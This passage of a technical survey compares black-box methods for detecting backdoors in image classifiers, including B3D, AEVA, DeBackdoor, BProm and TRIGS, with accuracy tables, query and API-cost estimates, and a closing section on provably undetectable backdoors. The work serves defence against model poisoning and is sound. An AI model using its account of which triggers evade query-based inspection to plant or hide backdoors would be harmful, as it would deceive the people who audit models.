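| Gradients | Neural Cleanse, then B3D | Strict accuracy | 87% | 83% |
| Clean images | B3D, then B3D-SS | Reported accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Clean images | B3D, then B3D-SS | Strict accuracy | 83% | 79% |
| Clean images | DF-TND on CIFAR-10, started from photographs, then from noise | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.99 |
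| Clean images | DeepInspect's repair with clean, then reconstructed images | ASR after repair | about 3% | 7.4–9.7% |

Removing access to gradients or clean images did not measurably change the reported accuracy. But each restriction lowered strict accuracy by about four points, because the methods wrongly flagged more classes.

The four-point figures depend heavily on the choice of network. Removing gradient access caused B3D to make a net total of roughly 28 more errors, 18 of them on VGG-16 models. Removing the clean images added roughly 34 more, 25 of them on VGG-16. On ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, removing both lowered accuracy by only one point. The measured effect of removing clean images may also be too small, since B3D-SS used realistic BigGAN images on ImageNet instead of noise.

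For DeepInspect, the clearest matched comparison concerns model repair. An attacker would need about 33 attempts on average for one success if the model was repaired with clean images, but only 10 to 14 if it was repaired with reconstructed images.

It is harder to isolate the cost of losing the scores. Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND on the same models, with these average accuracies over four attacks:

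| | Neural Cleanse | AEVA | DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Predicted labels | Weights |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 94.8% | 98.0% | 99.1% |

AEVA beat Neural Cleanse on two of the three datasets. Having less information cannot have caused that, so the difference must come from what the methods look for and how they set their cutoffs. The gap of one to five points between AEVA and DL-TND combines these differences with the effect of having less information. The comparison lacks two tests that would have helped. Running AEVA with exact gradients on the same models would show how estimating gradients from labels affects accuracy, and running B3D on them would show how a method that uses scores performs.

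### B3D and AEVA on other people's models

Popovic and colleagues tested B3D and AEVA on the Trojan Detection Challenge's 2,000 models, which neither method's developers had built. The three tasks were detecting backdoored models, naming the target class and reconstructing the trigger. They scored reconstruction by how much the recovered mask overlapped the real one.

DeBackdoor came first in all three. It beat B3D, AEVA, Neural Cleanse, the ABS scanner and MNTD, which trains a classifier on example models. It also beat all 39 entries from the competition. The best of those entries had far more access, since it trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models.

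Popovic and colleagues still call access to the weights "fundamentally helpful" and blame the other methods' assumptions for this ranking. Neural Cleanse, for instance, relies on one class having a much smaller trigger than the rest, which often wasn't true of the challenge models.

DeBackdoor attributes its lead over B3D and AEVA partly to its smoothed success rate and partly to simulated annealing, which can escape poor solutions. The smoothed rate doesn't explain the lead over B3D, which already minimizes a smooth score, cross-entropy. B3D also uses nearly the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, so it may have found working triggers and then failed to flag them. Applying DeBackdoor's 95% cutoff to B3D's triggers would show whether the search or the decision rule was at fault.

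The test also favoured DeBackdoor because its developers had tuned it on some of the challenge models and knew that the triggers were patches and blends. They do not report how many queries they gave B3D and AEVA, both of which can fail if they stop too early.

### Warps and learned noise

The differences were larger for attacks that do not use patches. On models with warp triggers, AEVA performed close to chance, and B3D did better than chance only on MNIST, the simplest dataset. DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three datasets.

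B3D searches for a mask and a pattern, which can overwrite pixels but cannot move them, so it could not reproduce the warping triggers. DeBackdoor searched for warps, using the same four control-grid sizes (3, 4, 5 and 6) that Popovic and colleagues drew from when they planted the triggers. The result is good evidence that knowing the trigger family helps, but weaker evidence that simulated annealing is a better search method than B3D's.

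B3D could probably search for warps too, although the comparison did not include a version that does. Its gradient estimate needs only a set of numbers to vary and a loss to measure, so it could vary the 18 to 72 numbers in a warping grid instead of a mask and a pattern.

B3D and AEVA both did better on LIRA, the learned-noise attack. Popovic and colleagues credit the fixed patterns that these models also learn.

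B3D and AEVA also detected an attack that gives each of several models a small patch in its own position, which is independent evidence that both methods work on the kind of trigger they were designed for. In another attack, a network generated 2 to 10 different patches for one model. The baseline methods did better as the number of patches grew, since more patches give a search more chances to find one that works.

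### Detection rates borrowed from the FreeEagle paper

Popovic and colleagues also compare DeBackdoor with methods that use the model's weights. The next table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected. No method wrongly flagged more than 5% of clean models in these tests.

| Models and trigger | Neural Cleanse | DF-TND | FreeEagle | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
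| GTSRB, patch | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet subset, patch | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, patch | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, photo filter | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, patch that works on one source class | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Most of the figures in the original table come from the paper on FreeEagle, the data-free method that searches inside the network. Popovic and colleagues do not mark which figures they copied, but the DeBackdoor results must be their own. They trained new models for this comparison using FreeEagle's code, so the table probably compares DeBackdoor on the new models with the other methods on the original ones. The attacks and networks are the same, but random differences in training could explain small gaps, such as 0.98 versus 1.00.

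DeBackdoor again had a template for each family of triggers in the test. The filter attack was also narrow, with one filter for colour images and one for greyscale. Neural Cleanse could represent a filter only as a mask and a pattern, so its result of 0.13 is weak evidence about the value of gradients. The patch rows are a fairer comparison because both methods can represent a patch. On those rows, DeBackdoor still did at least as well on all four datasets, without using the weights.

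The DF-TND results are the most surprising. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, yet here DF-TND detected none of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. It wrongly flagged 2% of the clean models in the same test, so an unreachable cutoff cannot explain the result, and at least some clean models scored higher than every backdoored one. The network also varied between datasets, so DF-TND's success may depend strongly on the architecture. The same zero may well appear in both the FreeEagle and DeBackdoor papers, but it would still come from a single experiment.

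### Black-box detection without a trigger

Huang and colleagues' BProm needs roughly the same access as B3D but does not reconstruct a trigger. They say B3D works mainly on patches and AEVA may struggle with large triggers, but they tested neither method. Of the ten defences they tested, most screen training data or individual inputs.

BProm uses visual prompting, which makes a trained model perform a new task without changing its weights. The inspector shrinks each image from an unrelated dataset, surrounds it with a frame of adjustable pixels, and searches for pixel values that make the model classify these images correctly. In a backdoored model, the target class borders every other class. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the model harder to adapt, so its accuracy on the new task should be lower.

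The inspector also has to train 20 small "shadow" models, half of them with backdoors, and adapt each one in the same way. A classifier then learns to use the models' outputs to tell which ones have backdoors. BProm finds the border for the inspected model with a search that needs only the model's scores.

BProm had an average AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB across eight attacks. Training with 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours on one graphics card. Huang and colleagues report that BProm works less well when each class has its own target.

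Some of the BProm results are hard to reconcile. In the main CIFAR-10 test, which used a blended trigger in 0.3% of the training images, BProm had an AUROC of 1.00. In a separate test with 5% poisoned images, its AUROC was 0.61, even though the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. The averages for TinyImageNet are 0.979 and 0.992 in the table but 0.899 and 0.912 in the text.

TRIGS also avoids trigger inversion. For each class, it creates one image that raises the class's logit as far as possible and another that lowers it. A second network learns to recognize traces of a backdoor in these images. Hussein and colleagues write that the approach also works in a black-box setting, but the procedure they describe creates the images by gradient descent.

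They chose rival methods whose code was available and easy to adapt, and did not run B3D, AEVA or DeepInspect. They did test k-Arm, a trigger-inversion method that uses gradients:

| Models | k-Arm AUROC | Best TRIGS AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Each test used 100 clean and 100 backdoored models. The k-Arm results show that trigger inversion can do badly even with full access to the weights, so a black-box method that matches a gradient-based one is not necessarily good. But TRIGS had a large advantage, since it learned from 1,000 labelled models in two of the tests and 2,000 in the other. In a further test on TinyImageNet, its performance held up with 250 training models but could drop with 100. When the training models had a different architecture from the inspected ones, its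 AUROC was about 0.8 to 0.9.

Neither BProm nor TRIGS gives the inspector a trigger to test or use as a filter. In an outside test of DeepInspect, the TrojanZoo experiment, a modified version of the method gave the true target class an average anomaly index far below the cutoff for flagging a backdoor.

### Queries and running time

The next table compares the access, data and work that each method needs. Asterisks mark estimates, and dashes mark missing figures. Query counts are for one class of a ten-class CIFAR-10 model.

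| Method | Access | Clean images | Queries per class | Running time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Thousands | Uses gradients | 14.6 s per class | Class, mask and pattern |
| DeepInspect | Weights | None | Uses gradients | About 410 s per model | Class and trigger generator |
| DF-TND | Weights | None | Uses gradients | — | Class and rough pattern |
| B3D | Scores | 50–1,000 per class | 3.2 million* | 11 min per class* | Class, mask and pattern |
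| B3D-SS | Scores | None | 3.7 million* | 13 min per class* | Class, mask and pattern |
| AEVA | Labels | 40 per class | 1.8–3.6 million* | 6–13 min per class* | Class and map of changes |
| DeBackdoor, patches only | Scores | 32 in total | 320,000 | 66 s per class | Class and patch |
| DeBackdoor, four templates | Scores | 32 in total | 800,000 | 145 s per class | Class and trigger |

The query estimates use the same assumptions as the sections on each method, mainly 1,000 rounds per class for B3D and B3D-SS and 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image for AEVA.

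The estimated times are based on the speed of DeBackdoor's patch search, about 4,800 images per second on one V100 graphics card. They would halve if DeBackdoor's program scores the current trigger again at every step, as the published algorithm does.

The measured times come from different networks and hardware, so they can be compared only roughly. Neural Cleanse's 14.6 seconds is for a face-recognition model, while DeepInspect's 410 seconds comes from TrojanZoo and excludes the time spent reconstructing images.

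DeBackdoor appears to need about a tenth as many queries as B3D, but that ratio assumes B3D runs for 1,000 rounds. B3D worked about as well with 20 samples as with 50. With 20 samples and 400 rounds, it would need about 510,000 queries per class, which is between the two DeBackdoor figures.

Trigger inversion is slow even with access to the model's weights. Reese and colleagues describe it as more powerful than statistical analysis of the weights but more computationally intensive.

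### Fees, rate limits and models with many classes

A model can be black-box without being behind a paid API. Popovic and colleagues also consider a vendor that ships the model as a program the buyer can run but not inspect. The buyer then pays only for computing time, while an API customer also faces fees and rate limits.

The next table shows the time and money needed to scan all ten classes of a CIFAR-10 model, at Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute and an assumed price of one dollar per thousand images. The AEVA and B3D figures use the same estimates as before.

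| Method | Total queries | On one graphics card | Through the API | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBackdoor, patches only | 3.2 million | 11 minutes | 1.2 days | $3,200 |
| DeBackdoor, four templates | 8 million | 24 minutes | 3 days | $8,000 |
| AEVA | 18–36 million | 1–2 hours | 7–14 days | $18,000–36,000 |
| B3D | 32 million | 1.9 hours | 12 days | $32,000 |
| B3D-SS | 37 million | 2.1 hours | 14 days | $37,000 |

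All of these searches are practical for someone who can run the model locally. Through the API, they take at least 150 times as long in most cases, and the fees could easily exceed the value of the inspection. A customer could negotiate a higher limit, but would then have to tell the vendor about the inspection.

The number of classes affects the query count more than the choice of method does. For a model with 1,000 classes, a DeBackdoor patch search would take 320 million queries, or about four months at the same rate limit. B3D would take 3.2 billion queries, or more than three years. AEVA compares every pair of classes, so even one gradient step per image would take 8 billion queries, or more than eight years. Using only eight source classes would cut this to 64 million queries, or 25 days.

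These figures leave out the effect of larger images. A model with 1,000 classes usually takes 224 × 224 pixel images, which make gradient estimates less accurate and may require more steps.

Stopping unpromising searches early cut Neural Cleanse's running time by about three quarters on a model with 1,283 classes. If B3D ran 100 rounds for each of 1,000 classes and continued with only the best 50, it would need 464 million queries instead of 3.2 billion. Those queries would still take about six months at the rate limit, and stopping early could miss a backdoor whose trigger takes longer to emerge. Early stopping would suit DeBackdoor less well because simulated annealing accepts many bad triggers at the start.

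Another option is to try the same candidate triggers for every class. Each query then tests a candidate against all the classes at once, so the number of queries need not grow with the number of classes. The earlier search over coloured squares and photo filters can work this way, but it can find only triggers close to the candidates on its list. B3D and DeBackdoor instead improve their candidates for one class at a time.

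### Backdoors that queries cannot find

More queries would not help against every backdoor. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries alone. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and "efficient" means that the running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

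The result applies to B3D, B3D-SS, AEVA and DeBackdoor because all four are efficient algorithms that rely on queries. None of them could reliably detect such a backdoor, whatever settings or templates they used. The result does not cover an inspector who can read the weights. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Goldwasser's group has a separate result for that case, but only for single-layer networks with randomly drawn weights.

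The theorem proves only that some undetectable backdoors exist. For the kind that queries cannot detect, only someone with secret information can work out how to change a given input to trigger the backdoor. An ordinary patch, by contrast, works on nearly every image, so anyone who finds it can add it to a few images and see the labels change.

An inspector could try all of the smallest possible patches. A single-pixel trigger in a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 possible positions. With eight basic colours and 32 test images, checking every combination takes about 262,000 queries, or less than two and a half hours at Google's 2019 rate limit. This search covers all target classes at once and needs only predicted labels.

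Trying every pattern quickly becomes impossible as patches get larger. A 4 × 4 patch with the same eight colours has about 280 trillion possible patterns at each position. The searches still work because models trained on poisoned data usually respond to much more than the exact trigger. B3D's recovered masks were smaller than the real triggers, and DeBackdoor's patches often worked better than the attacker's despite looking quite different. No theorem guarantees that a model will respond this broadly, so the success of these methods on fixed patches is an experimental finding.
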